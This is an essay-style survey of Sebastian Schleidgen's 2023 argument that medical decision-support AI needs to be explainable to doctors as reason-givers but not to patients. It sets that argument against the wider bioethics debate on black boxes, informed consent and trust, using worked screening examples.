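# Sebastian Schleidgen on whether medical AI must be explainable

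## The demand for explainable medical AI before 2023

Sebastian Schleidgen is a philosopher and medical ethicist who was working at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Germany, when he wrote *Trust Through Explanation?* (2023), a short conference abstract. In it, he asked whether software that helps doctors make decisions must be explainable for doctors and patients to have a good relationship. He answered that doctors need explanations of a certain kind but patients do not. By then, bioethicists had been arguing for several years over whether medicine should accept systems that nobody can fully explain.

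### How a tumour classifier becomes a black box

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Conventional systems compare the patient's characteristics with existing medical knowledge. Many newer ones use deep learning instead. To build one that detects tumours in scans, for example, developers create a network of simple connected units arranged in many layers and feed it thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs match the labels. The developers then test the network on labelled scans not used in training.

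No one writes down a rule for recognising a tumour. Whatever rule the network follows is spread over its connections, sometimes millions of them. This makes the network a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if its outputs are accurate. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), the philosopher Juan Manuel Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma imagine halting such a program midway. No one could account for the state it is in, reconstruct how it got there or predict what it will do next.

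Developers can still provide an explanation in two ways. The first is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to understand directly. In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) describe a cancer classifier that stores every training image with its label. Given a new scan, it finds a fixed number of the most similar stored images and assigns the label that most of them have. The doctor can look at those images and judge whether they really resemble the scan. However, models of this sort are less accurate than deep networks.

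The alternative is to keep the deep network and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the network's output afterwards. In radiology this is usually a saliency map, which highlights the regions of the scan that most influenced the output. Another method greys out parts of the image to find which of them the result depends on. HealthExec, a trade publication, covered a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues that sharply distinguishes the two approaches. In the passage that HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes, the post-hoc method finds a readable function that approximates the black box's outputs, but the black box still makes the decisions.

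Approximations vary in quality. Saliency maps are often blurred, and doctors do not seem to like them much on their own. In one experiment that Ursin and colleagues recount, a program wrote short reports on hip fractures in X-rays. Doctors rated the text 7.0 out of 10, the saliency maps 4.4, and the two together 8.8. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a doctor can be satisfied with an inaccurate explanation of the network.

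### The case for requiring explanations

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) made the broadest case for explainability in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They examined decision support systems from the technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, then assessed them against four principles widely used in bioethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. They understood explainability as what allows a person to reconstruct why a system made a given prediction. They concluded that omitting it threatens core values of medicine and may damage individual and public health.

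Much of Amann and colleagues' argument is about error. They describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there but did far worse elsewhere. The model was relying on traces of the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive-care patients. Researchers call this a Clever Hans error, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A post-hoc explanation would have shown the developers that the predictions depended on the X-ray machine. Amann and colleagues want doctors to be able to make the same kind of check in the clinic, so that when they disagree with the system they can see whether it weighed clinically sensible factors. They grant that this works mostly for systematic errors, such as those that arise when the training data under-represent some group of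 patients, and that random errors are much harder to catch.

The X-ray case is good evidence that somebody should be able to inspect such a model, but not that it must be a doctor, let alone a patient. Amann and colleagues themselves point out that developers can work with far more complex explanations than clinicians can. And testing the model's performance outside Mount Sinai is what revealed its flaw.

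Amann and colleagues' argument from autonomy concerns patients directly. Informed consent is a competent patient's voluntary agreement to a medical procedure after being told, and understanding, what matters for the choice. A patient may learn afterwards that a recommendation came from an opaque system and ask for reasons that the doctor cannot give. Or the developers may have built the system to maximise survival, while the patient cares more about suffering less. Amann and colleagues argue that the patient needs to know, with the doctor's help, which variables drive the output in order to notice this mismatch.

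Durán and Jongsma answer that the threat to autonomy comes from a lack of choice and has little to do with opacity. A black box that ranks several suitable treatments and lists the risks and side effects of each leaves the patient free to choose among them. The doctor has to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm. That seems right where patients can compare the options on their merits. It is less convincing about the ranking itself, because any ranking of treatments reflects somebody's view of what counts as success.

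Ursin and colleagues, who submitted their article in October 2022, asked the narrower question of what consent requires. They began with a standard list of five elements: information disclosure, comprehension, competence, voluntariness and the consent itself. They think AI complicates disclosure and comprehension but leaves the other three much as they are in ordinary care. To address these difficulties, they distinguished four levels of "explicability", their umbrella term for reducing a system's opacity.

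| Level | Question it answers | Duty it places on the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did an AI system play a part? | Not to deceive the patient |
| Intelligibility | How do such systems work in general? | To convey the general risks of the technology |
| Interpretability | How does this particular system work? | To identify risks for this patient or group |
| Explainability | Why did the system give this output? | To be ready to defend or challenge the output |

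Only disclosure is obligatory in every case. How much further the doctor should go depends on what the patient wants to know and on the stakes of the decision: how invasive the treatment is, whether it is reversible, and how it may affect the patient's quality of life. The doctor should cover all four levels for a system that finds lung cancer on a radiograph, with surgery or chemotherapy to follow, but only disclosure is needed for one that estimates a person's age from a radiograph. They add that, past a certain point, further detail is more than duty requires, and the time it takes may come at the expense of other patients.

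This position is much more moderate than that of Amann and colleagues, but one step in it is open to challenge. A patient facing lung surgery has good reason to want assurance that the diagnosis is correct. It is a further question whether explaining why the network flagged the scan gives that assurance better than a known error rate or a biopsy. Ursin and colleagues base their answer on a general principle that patients need more insight when the decision is bigger. They also concede that doctors use an explanation to justify or contest a decision, while for patients it mostly satisfies curiosity. Patients may also use it, they say, to change how they live or to follow a treatment more closely. This concession bears on Schleidgen's later argument.

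### The case against

Ursin and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex John London for the opposite view, that accurate results matter more in medicine than the ability to explain them. London argues that the demand for explanation is a double standard. People expect experts to give reasons because they have in mind fields like structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes and can calculate from them. Medicine is mostly not like that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood after half a century of use. Doctors often can't fully explain their own judgements either. When an experienced doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trials, neither the doctor nor anyone else may be able to say exactly what the adjustment is based on.

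London goes further and holds that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. On this view, patients' safety depends on careful testing, and choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it leads to avoidable deaths.

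The favorite example of London's opponents is a network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average, which looks absurd. It did so because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention saved many of them. For the critics, this shows why people must be able to read a model. London replies that the network was correct about the risk of death under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for another purpose, such as deciding who needs intensive care. He would confine each system to the task on which people have tested it. The reply is clever but incomplete, because somebody still has to notice when the intended task differs from the tested one, and a high accuracy score on the hospital's own records would not reveal the difference. In this case, people noticed the problem because they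 could see how asthma affected the score.

Others attacked the comparison with drugs. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that the mechanism of aspirin stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. How an algorithm works also depends on the people who build it, unlike the mechanism of aspirin, which is a fact of nature. Amann and colleagues similarly argue that ignorance of mechanism, though it may be common in medicine, does not excuse doing without an explanation where one is available. They also accept that performance suffices where no explanation is possible, so they disagree with London less than their conclusions suggest. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, responded to the charge that a preference for interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice".

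Durán and Jongsma reached a conclusion close to London's by a different argument. They doubt that post-hoc explanations explain anything. Suppose a second program relates a skin-cancer classifier's outputs to the size, shape and colour of the mole. A doctor who relies on this program needs some reason to think that it represents the classifier correctly. But the second program is opaque too, and a third program to explain it would raise the same problem.

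What they propose instead is computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán had developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. People are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Take a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may trust a dose because the program is reliable, whether or not anyone can retrace the calculation. Four kinds of evidence count towards reliability:

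- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how people built it;
- the record of earlier successes and failures in implementing such systems;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's result still needs a separate justification for acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of blood infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies will never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so choosing between the two approaches requires deliberation that no measure of reliability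 can replace.

The regress argument is the weaker half of Durán and Jongsma's paper. It does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Their only objection to those models is that insisting on them may defeat the purpose of using AI. It is also unclear why a post-hoc method could not earn trust the way they recommend for the classifier, through testing and a good record. They nearly admit this when they suggest adding transparency to the evidence for reliability. Véliz and colleagues pointed out that they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for that purpose, even though their main claim is that trust does not require it.

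Véliz and colleagues raised two further, stronger objections. The first is that reliability decays. They imagine a program that correctly learns to suspect severe cancer in patients from a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the program still treats the address as a warning, and some patients have operations they do not need. Such overtreatment is hard to spot because patients recover after a surgeon removes a harmless tumour. They think only randomised trials would expose it, not Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence. The second objection is that a black box can hide value judgements. When a program recommends a course of chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell whether the recommendation assumes a certain tolerance for pain or gives a certain weight to living longer. The decay problem calls for repeated testing more than for explanations.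 Hidden values are harder for a reliabilist to address, because a program can be perfectly reliable and still serve an aim the patient does not share.

### Schleidgen's route to the question

Schleidgen came to this debate from research on what doctors can know when they rely on other people's knowledge. He was second author of *Zur Rolle und Verantwortung von Ärzten und Forschern in systemmedizinischen Kontexten* (Fernau, Schleidgen and colleagues, 2018), a qualitative interview study on the roles and responsibility of doctors and researchers in systems medicine. The field combines large amounts of data from many sources with biological research and predictive mathematical models. Doctors in it work closely with natural scientists, and the study started from the premise that they increasingly depend on researchers who are not physicians to prepare and interpret the data. These doctors already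 have to answer to patients for conclusions that rest on someone else's analysis, even without a black box.

In an earlier study of the concept of systems medicine, Schleidgen, Fernau and colleagues were sceptical about what the field would do for patients. Its supporters often spoke of greater patient participation, but the researchers found that nothing in the concept implies it and warned against unfounded hopes.

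At Hagen, Schleidgen came to study the relation between people and machines. An Emmy Noether group, a research team funded by the German Research Foundation and led by an early-career academic, was studying what is new about human-machine interaction in medicine and how it affects individuals and society. The project description, FernUniversität in Hagen's *The Phenomenon of Interaction in Human-Machine Interaction*, gives special attention to AI and lists the traditional understanding of the physician-patient relationship among the things being challenged. Schleidgen edited a volume on the subject with Orsolya Friedrich and J. Seifert. His publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also includes a 2022 article on what it means for a human and a social robot to understand each other "sufficiently" to act together. His 2023 abstract addresses a similar question about medical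 software, where the doctor and the patient may need to understand different things.

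## Schleidgen's 2023 argument that doctors, not patients, need explanations

Schleidgen wrote *Trust Through Explanation?* for CEPE 2023, a conference on the philosophy of computer ethics held in Chicago in mid-May, with an online part a week later. The programme, Illinois Institute of Technology's *CEPE 2023* (2023), lists his talk in the online session "Healthcare and Explicability" on 25 May.

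In the abstract, Schleidgen announces arguments without working them out. He writes about what he "will argue" and "will claim" in the talk, and gives his own position a single paragraph. The organisers invited authors to follow up with full papers of 5,000 to 7,000 words but did not require them (INSEIT's call for abstracts, *CEPE 2023, May 16-18, Illinois Institute of Technology, Chicago, USA*). Schleidgen apparently never did. The proceedings contain only the abstract of his talk, and his PhilPeople publication list has no full paper on the subject. There is no sign of a public recording either, although the organisers marked another speaker's talk, but not his, as "Not recorded". Anyone assessing the argument therefore has to supply several of its steps.

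### The problems he starts from

Schleidgen begins with the hope that medical AI will give faster, more efficient and more effective answers than human doctors can, and help relieve staff shortages. He contrasts this hope with problems of quality, safety and unfairness, which show up mainly as systematically wrong results. When the system is a black box, people may notice these errors only late.

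Doctors can make matters worse by the way they use the system. Schleidgen lists three "workflow disruptions" that earlier researchers had described:

- decision-making passivity, when doctors adopt the system's diagnosis without reviewing it;
- automation complacency, when doctors do not verify the system's diagnosis because it matches their own;
- alert fatigue, when doctors stop taking the system's warnings of possible disease seriously.

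Passive and complacent doctors rely on the system too much, while tired ones rely on it too little. Either way, an error that a doctor could have caught is more likely to reach the patient. But making a system explainable would not by itself change these habits. A doctor can accept the output of a simple, readable model without checking it as easily as that of a deep network, and can ignore an alert that comes with an explanation. Doctors also need a motive to check the output, which could come from the duty to give patients reasons. Schleidgen introduces that duty later but does not make this connection himself.

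### The two arguments he examines

Other writers had argued that these problems could damage patients' trust and their relationship with their doctors, and many proposed explainable systems as the remedy. By an explainable system Schleidgen means, roughly, one whose operations humans can understand. He finds two arguments for the proposal. Set out as numbered premises, the trust argument, which he labels A1, runs as follows:

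1. If a decision support system is explainable, people can understand what causes its problems of quality, safety and unfairness.
2. If people understand the causes, they can fix or avoid the problems effectively and efficiently.
3. Patients who know this trust the system more.
4. When patients trust the system more, the doctor-patient relationship improves.
5. So explainable systems improve the doctor-patient relationship.

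The consent argument, A2, is shorter:

1. A good doctor-patient relationship includes informed consent.
2. Informed consent requires patients to have a certain level of information.
3. Patients can reach that level only if the system is explainable.
4. So a good doctor-patient relationship requires explainable systems.

The consent argument has the stronger conclusion. If it is sound, using an opaque system undermines consent no matter how well the system works. The trust argument shows only that explainability has a benefit, and patients might trust a system for other reasons, such as a long record of correct diagnoses.

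The two arguments also differ on who must understand the system. Under the trust argument, patients need only know that somebody can find and repair its flaws, much as airline passengers rely on mechanics. The consent argument seems to require that the explanation reach the patients themselves. Lorella Meola, who was in the same session as Schleidgen, took a similar view. In her abstract in the Illinois Institute of Technology programme, she warns of a new paternalism, in which patients receive judgements about what is good for them from a system they cannot ask for reasons.

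### Why patients need no explanation

Schleidgen claims that a good doctor-patient relationship does not require deep learning systems to be explainable to patients. He says this follows from "the basic reasons we have for the use of such systems" and from the conditions for supporting those reasons, but he does not specify either. He sets aside whether the demand for explainable deep learning is reasonable and whether such systems can be explainable at all.

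His opening remarks about speed and effectiveness suggest what he has in mind. The most plausible full version of the argument is a reconstruction that goes well beyond his text:

1. To consent to care that involves a decision support system, a patient needs to know the reasons for and against using it.
2. The main reason for using it is that it makes a correct diagnosis more likely or available sooner.
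3. What supports this reason is evidence that the system performs well for patients like this one, together with a doctor who checks that it suits the case.
4. With the doctor's help, a patient can understand that evidence without understanding how the system works.
5. So informed consent does not require the system to be explainable to the patient.

This comes close to what London and Durán and Jongsma had already argued, although Schleidgen's reference list includes none of them.

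The reconstructed argument works better for diagnosis than for treatment, because a system that recommends treatment may serve an aim the patient does not share, as Amann and colleagues and Véliz and colleagues warned. But the doctor can tell the patient about that aim, and the patient can object to it, without either of them understanding the system's calculations. If premise 1 covers the system's aim as well as its performance, the argument also holds for treatment, at least where somebody knows the aim.

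### The doctor as reason-giver

Schleidgen goes on to argue that doctors play an important part in justifying the use of these systems, because they must be able to give patients reasons for it. He concludes that the systems must be explainable to doctors "in a specific sense", so that doctors can act as "reason-givers". He offers this as his answer to the trust argument and says he wants to shift the debate from patients' understanding to doctors'.

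As an answer, it changes the subject somewhat. In the trust argument, explainability earns trust because it lets people repair a faulty system. In Schleidgen's version it does so because a doctor can tell the patient why using the system makes sense. He leaves out the steps between, so this too is a reconstruction:

1. Patients can rarely judge a decision support system for themselves, so they depend on their doctor for reasons to trust its use.
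2. Their trust is warranted only if the doctor understands those reasons and can answer questions about them.
3. To do this, the doctor must be able to judge whether the system is reliable for this patient and whether its output makes clinical sense.
4. The doctor can judge this only if the system is explainable to the doctor in those respects.
5. So patients' trust is warranted only if the system is explainable to doctors in those respects.

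Schleidgen's trust argument is about strengthening trust, and the word "warranted" is added here. A doctor can also strengthen trust with a confident manner. But if the doctor's job is to give reasons, those reasons presumably have to be good.

Michael Robinson and Jeffrey Byrnes, also in his session, raised a similar point about algorithms that give hospitals ethical advice. According to their abstract in the Illinois Institute of Technology programme, a black-box algorithm of this kind would keep staff from explaining and justifying treatment decisions to patients, colleagues and the people who oversee them.

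The reconstructed argument depends mostly on premise 4. An example shows how much a doctor can say without any explanation of the system.

### What a doctor can tell a patient after a positive scan

In an invented example, a hospital uses a black box to screen 10,000 people for a tumour that 100 of them have. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the people who have the tumour. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly leaves 95% of the healthy people unflagged. The other 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 495, get a false alarm.

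| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A flagged person's chance of having a tumour is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%.

From these figures alone, the doctor can give a flagged patient good reasons for what to do next. The patient's risk has risen from 1% before the scan to about 15%, which is high enough to justify a biopsy. But about 85% of flagged people are healthy, so nobody should operate because of the flag alone. The doctor can also reassure an unflagged patient that their risk has fallen to about 1 in 940. If somebody has measured how many tumours doctors find without the system, the doctor can also explain why the hospital uses it.

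The doctor cannot learn from these figures why the system flagged this patient, because all 585 flagged people are given the same 15% risk of a tumour. If 195 of the false alarms, and none of the correct flags, occurred because the network mistook old surgical scars for tumours, an explanation of the individual result would divide the flagged people into two groups. If this patient's flag was based on a scar, it would be a false alarm and the doctor could spare the patient a biopsy. Otherwise, the patient would be one of the remaining 390, of whom 90 have a tumour, and the risk would rise to about 23%.

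This works only if the explanation accurately shows what the network relied on. If a saliency map wrongly pointed to the scar, the doctor might dismiss a real tumour. The explanation helps most when nobody yet knows about the problem with scars, because only an explanation can reveal a factor in this patient's result that nobody had thought to test for. If the developers had tested the system separately on people with scars, the doctor could have adjusted the risk from a table without an explanation.

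### The undefined "specific sense"

Schleidgen's conclusion depends on which sense of "explainable" he means, but he never says. Ploug and Holm point out in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that because there are many kinds of explanation, there must be many kinds of explainability.

On a weak reading, a doctor needs to know only the system's error rates and the kinds of patients developers tested it on. The doctor in the screening example already knows this, so a black box would qualify, and Schleidgen's view would hardly differ from Durán and Jongsma's. On a strong reading, the doctor must be able to follow how the network got from the scan to the flag. No deep network would qualify, and it is hard to see why a doctor would need to understand that much to give a patient reasons.

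The best reply is that a useful intermediate sense of transparency exists. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, call a medical AI transparent when practitioners, given their training and resources, can in practice learn the aspects of its decision-making that matter for their goals. A reason-giver's goal is to tell the patient whether to rely on an output and why. That could require knowing which features of the scan led the AI to flag it, but not how the network's connections produced the flag. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* similarly proposes practical, non-exhaustive explanations that help a doctor and a patient decide together, combined with thorough validation in real clinics.

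Either definition would fill the gap, but each has a drawback. Lim and colleagues accept a post-hoc explanation only if it closely approximates how the black box works, and they leave open whether anyone can produce one for a black box accurate enough to be worth using. Schleidgen sets feasibility aside, yet he says that systems *must* be explainable to doctors. If no faithful explanation is possible, his argument implies that doctors should not use the deep networks that started the debate.

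### Whether test results are reason enough

A doctor may be able to give good reasons using only the results of the system's tests. The 15% in the screening example is a good reason for a biopsy. Lim and colleagues, who favour transparency, grant that people can establish a black box's accuracy and fairness by comparing enough of its outputs with existing data. A July 2021 commentary in *Science* was more critical of explanations. According to a German summary, Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, the commentary warned against requiring systems to explain every result, describing this as often unhelpful in medicine and sometimes problematic.

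A deeper difficulty is that an explanation of an output is not yet a reason to act on it. Lim and colleagues borrow a distinction from Muralidharan and colleagues between explaining how a decision came about and justifying it. Dislike may lead someone to report a colleague for stealing office supplies. The dislike explains the report, but the report is justified because stealing is wrong. In a medical case from Muralidharan and colleagues, a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, and the explanation shows that it gave heavy weight to his fondness for badminton. That fondness may be a proxy for something medically relevant, or the weighting may reflect a bias in the training data. Either way, Hal's doctor has an explanation but still has no reason to offer him. Since Schleidgen wants doctors to give reasons, they seem to need justifications more than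 explanations.

The best reply is that explanations help prevent doctors from giving patients plausible but wrong justifications. Lim and colleagues observe that a clever speaker can find a convincing argument for almost any conclusion, and that well-meaning doctors can talk themselves into bad ones. They imagine a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions, which would give her patients no more reason to trust her. Similarly, a doctor who does not know what a flag is based on may sincerely tell the patient a plausible story about a shadow on the scan. If she learned that the flag was based on a scar, she would stop telling that story. Even the badminton explanation helps, since it gives Hal's doctor grounds to question the recommendation before passing it on.

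Explanations also matter when the doctor and the system disagree. Lim and colleagues describe a doctor who favours one treatment while a highly accurate black box recommends another. If she keeps to her own judgement, she knowingly does what is probably worse for the patient. If she defers, she doesn't know what was wrong with her judgement and can tell the patient little beyond the system's record. With a transparent system, she might see that it had considered the patient's ethnicity, look into this, and discover a genetic risk she had overlooked. She would then have a medical reason for changing her mind and could share it with the patient.

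How much an explanation helps the doctor depends on what other checks are available. A biopsy can settle whether a flagged patient has a tumour, whatever the flag was based on. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* mentions opaque deep-learning tools for detecting early signs of suicidal thoughts. No biopsy can confirm such a warning, so it matters much more whether the doctor can see what prompted it.

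Even so, these replies support a weaker conclusion than Schleidgen's. Lim and colleagues treat their argument as one reason to prefer a transparent system, which hospitals must weigh against any loss of accuracy. They explicitly say that it does not make transparency a requirement. To justify his "must", Schleidgen would have to show that doctors cannot give adequate reasons without an explanation, but doctors in the screening example can do so.

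### Who finds and fixes the flaws

The trust argument concerns repairing systems, and treating doctors are badly placed to do that. They see one patient at a time, cannot retrain a network, and often cannot tell a systematic error from bad luck. Developers and outside auditors can compare thousands of outputs, and developers can change the system. *The Allure of Simplicity* cites a case in which researchers, not doctors treating patients, exposed the flaw. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported that AI for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of real signs of the disease. The first two premises of the trust argument therefore call mainly for explanations that developers and auditors can use, but Schleidgen moves the debate from patients to doctors and leaves both groups out.

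In his defence, somebody has to notice when a system goes wrong, and often only the doctor can. When a system fails outside the hospital where it was built, as the Mount Sinai model did, the earliest sign may be a series of outputs that make no clinical sense. A doctor who can see that the system based several flags on scars can overrule them and report the fault to people who can fix it.

Professional duty may also give doctors a claim to explanations, apart from any need for repairs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, quotes writers who make this case. One holds that a doctor may violate due diligence by basing treatment on a prediction while "in the dark about the underlying factors". Another argues that the duty to avoid harm entitles doctors to insist on explicable systems. A passive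 or complacent doctor who never examines the system's outputs cannot fulfil these duties.

This is a good case for giving explanations to doctors as well as to developers and auditors, but it does not show that doctors could do the other two groups' work. Patients' trust would still depend partly on experts they never meet. To give patients reasons, a doctor would need to know who had inspected the system and what they had found.

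## How other bioethicists answered the question in 2024

In 2024 Schleidgen returned to the subject as an editor. He and Friedrich introduced a special section of the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* with *The Ethical Implications of Using AI in Medicine*. Five of the section's seven papers relate to explainability. The other two deal with justice in healthcare and with AI that could represent the values of people who need care.

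Friedrich and Schleidgen ask whether patients need an explainable system to give informed consent, or to trust their doctors and the treatments the system offers. If so, they ask what kind of explainability patients need, and how much. They also ask how the demands people make of AI should compare with those they make of doctors as experts.

The editorial leaves these questions open and does not repeat Schleidgen's 2023 answer. It summarises the contributors neutrally, so their views can't be taken as his. Friedrich and Schleidgen describe explainable systems as ones that let "doctors and/or patients" understand how outputs come about, a phrase that combines two groups he had separated a year earlier. At least three of the five papers had been online since January 2023, four months before his talk, so they are not replies to him. They still test his view, because each has implications for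 what a doctor or patient needs to know.

### Accuracy and benefit to patients

London had argued that accuracy should come before interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate output helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly, and that doctors may not. People sometimes keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well for a long time, which researchers call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the relevant field, people who have seen the algorithm make even a small mistake, and people who find it opaque.

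A hypothetical example shows how a less accurate system could lead to more correct diagnoses. Doctors working alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly, a black box 95% and an interpretable model 90%. The doctors follow the interpretable model in 90% of cases but the black box in only 50%, and they are as likely to follow either system when it is wrong as when it is right. They would then be correct in 89% of cases with the interpretable model and 87.5% with the black box. If they followed the black box in more than 60% of cases, they would make more correct diagnoses with it than with the interpretable model.

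So the argument depends on how doctors behave, and their behaviour can change. Hatherley and colleagues say that even if the preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, designers have reason to cater to it so that doctors will use their systems. But a hospital could also train its doctors to follow a well-tested black box. Researchers also dispute how much performance a system loses by being interpretable. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match deep networks when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features, as medical data often do.

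Like Schleidgen, Hatherley and colleagues focus on the doctor. They also support his view that doctors and patients need different things, since an explanation simple enough for patients would be of little use to a doctor. But they want interpretable systems because patients may fare better, whereas he wants them because doctors must be able to give patients reasons. Their case, unlike his, would weaken if doctors came to use black boxes well. They also say that opaque systems may become safe enough to use, so they do not support his claim that systems *must* be explainable to doctors.

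Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, worry about passivity and complacency, failings that Schleidgen also lists. They propose a second program that gives the doctor questions instead of advice. The questions would cover the weakest evidence for the decision the doctor is about to make, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any missing test that could have changed the recommendation.

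Their example is a 40-year-old man who has had back pain for over a year. A decision support system compares his questionnaire answers with the results of earlier patients and estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%. The surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy, but the pain persists. A physiotherapist there suspects spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after an operation the man has no symptoms. He had shown signs of stenosis from the start. The pain spread to both legs when he walked, his legs recovered when he rested, and he tended to lean forward.

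This example shows how useful a good question can be, but a physiotherapist thought of it. Haselager and colleagues explain that decision support systems cope badly with less familiar conditions, on which they have little data. A reflection machine that learned from the same records might never ask about stenosis either. Their machine for back pain was still hypothetical when they wrote. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) have since set out the kinds of questions such a program could ask doctors, in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*. Five researchers gave them feedback in brief discussions, which is much weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

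Of the five papers, this one comes closest to Schleidgen's idea of the doctor as reason-giver. Haselager and colleagues presume that patients place more trust in doctors who can do more than repeat the system's recommendation, though they add that only interviews with patients could establish this. But the back pain case also counts against Schleidgen's view, because it shows that a doctor can become better at giving reasons without the system becoming more explainable. If somebody had asked the surgeon about stenosis, he could have given the patient a good reason for a scan by pointing to the patient's leg pain and the way he stood, without knowing how the system arrived at 28%.

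### What a good record justifies

Much of the case for using black boxes depends on their record of correct results. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that such a record justifies less for a black box than for a human expert. They imagine an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a system that has been right in 990. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the system classifies her as ineligible. If only the record counts, everyone should believe the system.

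Rathkopf and Heinrichs think the kind of error also matters. They call an error strange if it results from something in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if anyone who knew the truth would find it wildly wrong. In an example from 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked much the same, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such errors can also occur by accident. For example, a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions might report meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour. People seldom need to think about what a human expert's mistakes will look like, because they make similar ones themselves, but they have no such familiarity with a network's mistakes.

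The oncologist example does not quite fit this argument, because the system there has only two answers to choose from, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a mistake can be radical in such a case. Their point also seems to concern harm at least as much as belief. The system is wrong less often than the oncologist, 10 times in 1,000 rather than 50. But if each of its errors did eight times as much damage, it would do more damage overall, and a hospital could reasonably prefer the oncologist. Strange errors may also weaken belief, because they suggest that the system's record, like the Mount Sinai model's, might not carry over to new patients.

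Quoting an error rate may therefore not be enough for Schleidgen's doctor. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that informed consent may one day have to cover strange errors, and they expect doctors to have trouble explaining the idea to lay people. Still, a patient can grasp that a system sometimes makes bizarre mistakes without understanding how it works, so adding this to informed consent would not contradict the first half of Schleidgen's view.

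In *Healthy Mistrust*, Wolkenstein (2024) considers what patients should do with a black box's result. He treats a good black box as an epistemic authority, a source better placed than the patient to know the answer. Preemptionism is the doctrine that such an authority's opinion should replace all of a person's other reasons. Wolkenstein suggests that people mistrust medical black boxes partly because they fear having to give up their own judgement in this way. He argues that preemptionism is false and that patients should weigh the result alongside whatever else they know.

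Schleidgen's screening example shows why he is right about this. In it, a flagged patient has a 15% chance of having a tumour. Suppose she has also had a second test that is as accurate as the scan and whose errors are independent of the scan's. A positive result would raise her chance to about 77%, and a negative one would lower it to about 2%. If she let the flag replace all her other evidence, her estimate would stay at 15% either way.

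Wolkenstein is less convincing when he concludes that distrust of black boxes is unjustified. He admits he has no empirical evidence that fear of preemption causes this distrust, and people can have other grounds for it, such as unsuitable training data. His practical advice is more cautious than his conclusion, since he wants patients to keep some safeguards in place, and more of them for life-and-death decisions.

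A doctor can be one of these safeguards. Wolkenstein argues that a doctor cannot know the algorithm's logic but can know whether it has worked elsewhere, how it behaves in similar cases, whether anybody reviews it regularly and what the alternatives are. This fits Schleidgen's claim about patients but counts against his claim about doctors, since a doctor can know all these things about a black box. Wolkenstein even allows that another algorithm, possibly an incomprehensible one, could do the checking. Schleidgen could reply that checking a result is only part of the doctor's job, and that the patient still needs somebody to talk to about the reasons.

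Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, raise a problem for the trust argument, which treats more trust as an improvement. They ask whether a system deserves trust, whether a person trusts it, and whether the person has a good reason for trusting or distrusting it. Of the eight possible combinations, only two are as they should be: trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, each for a good reason. A patient who trusts a sound system only because it is convenient gets good advice, but would trust a dangerous one just as readily. A patient from an ethnic minority is right to distrust a diagnosis from a system they know was trained only on other populations.

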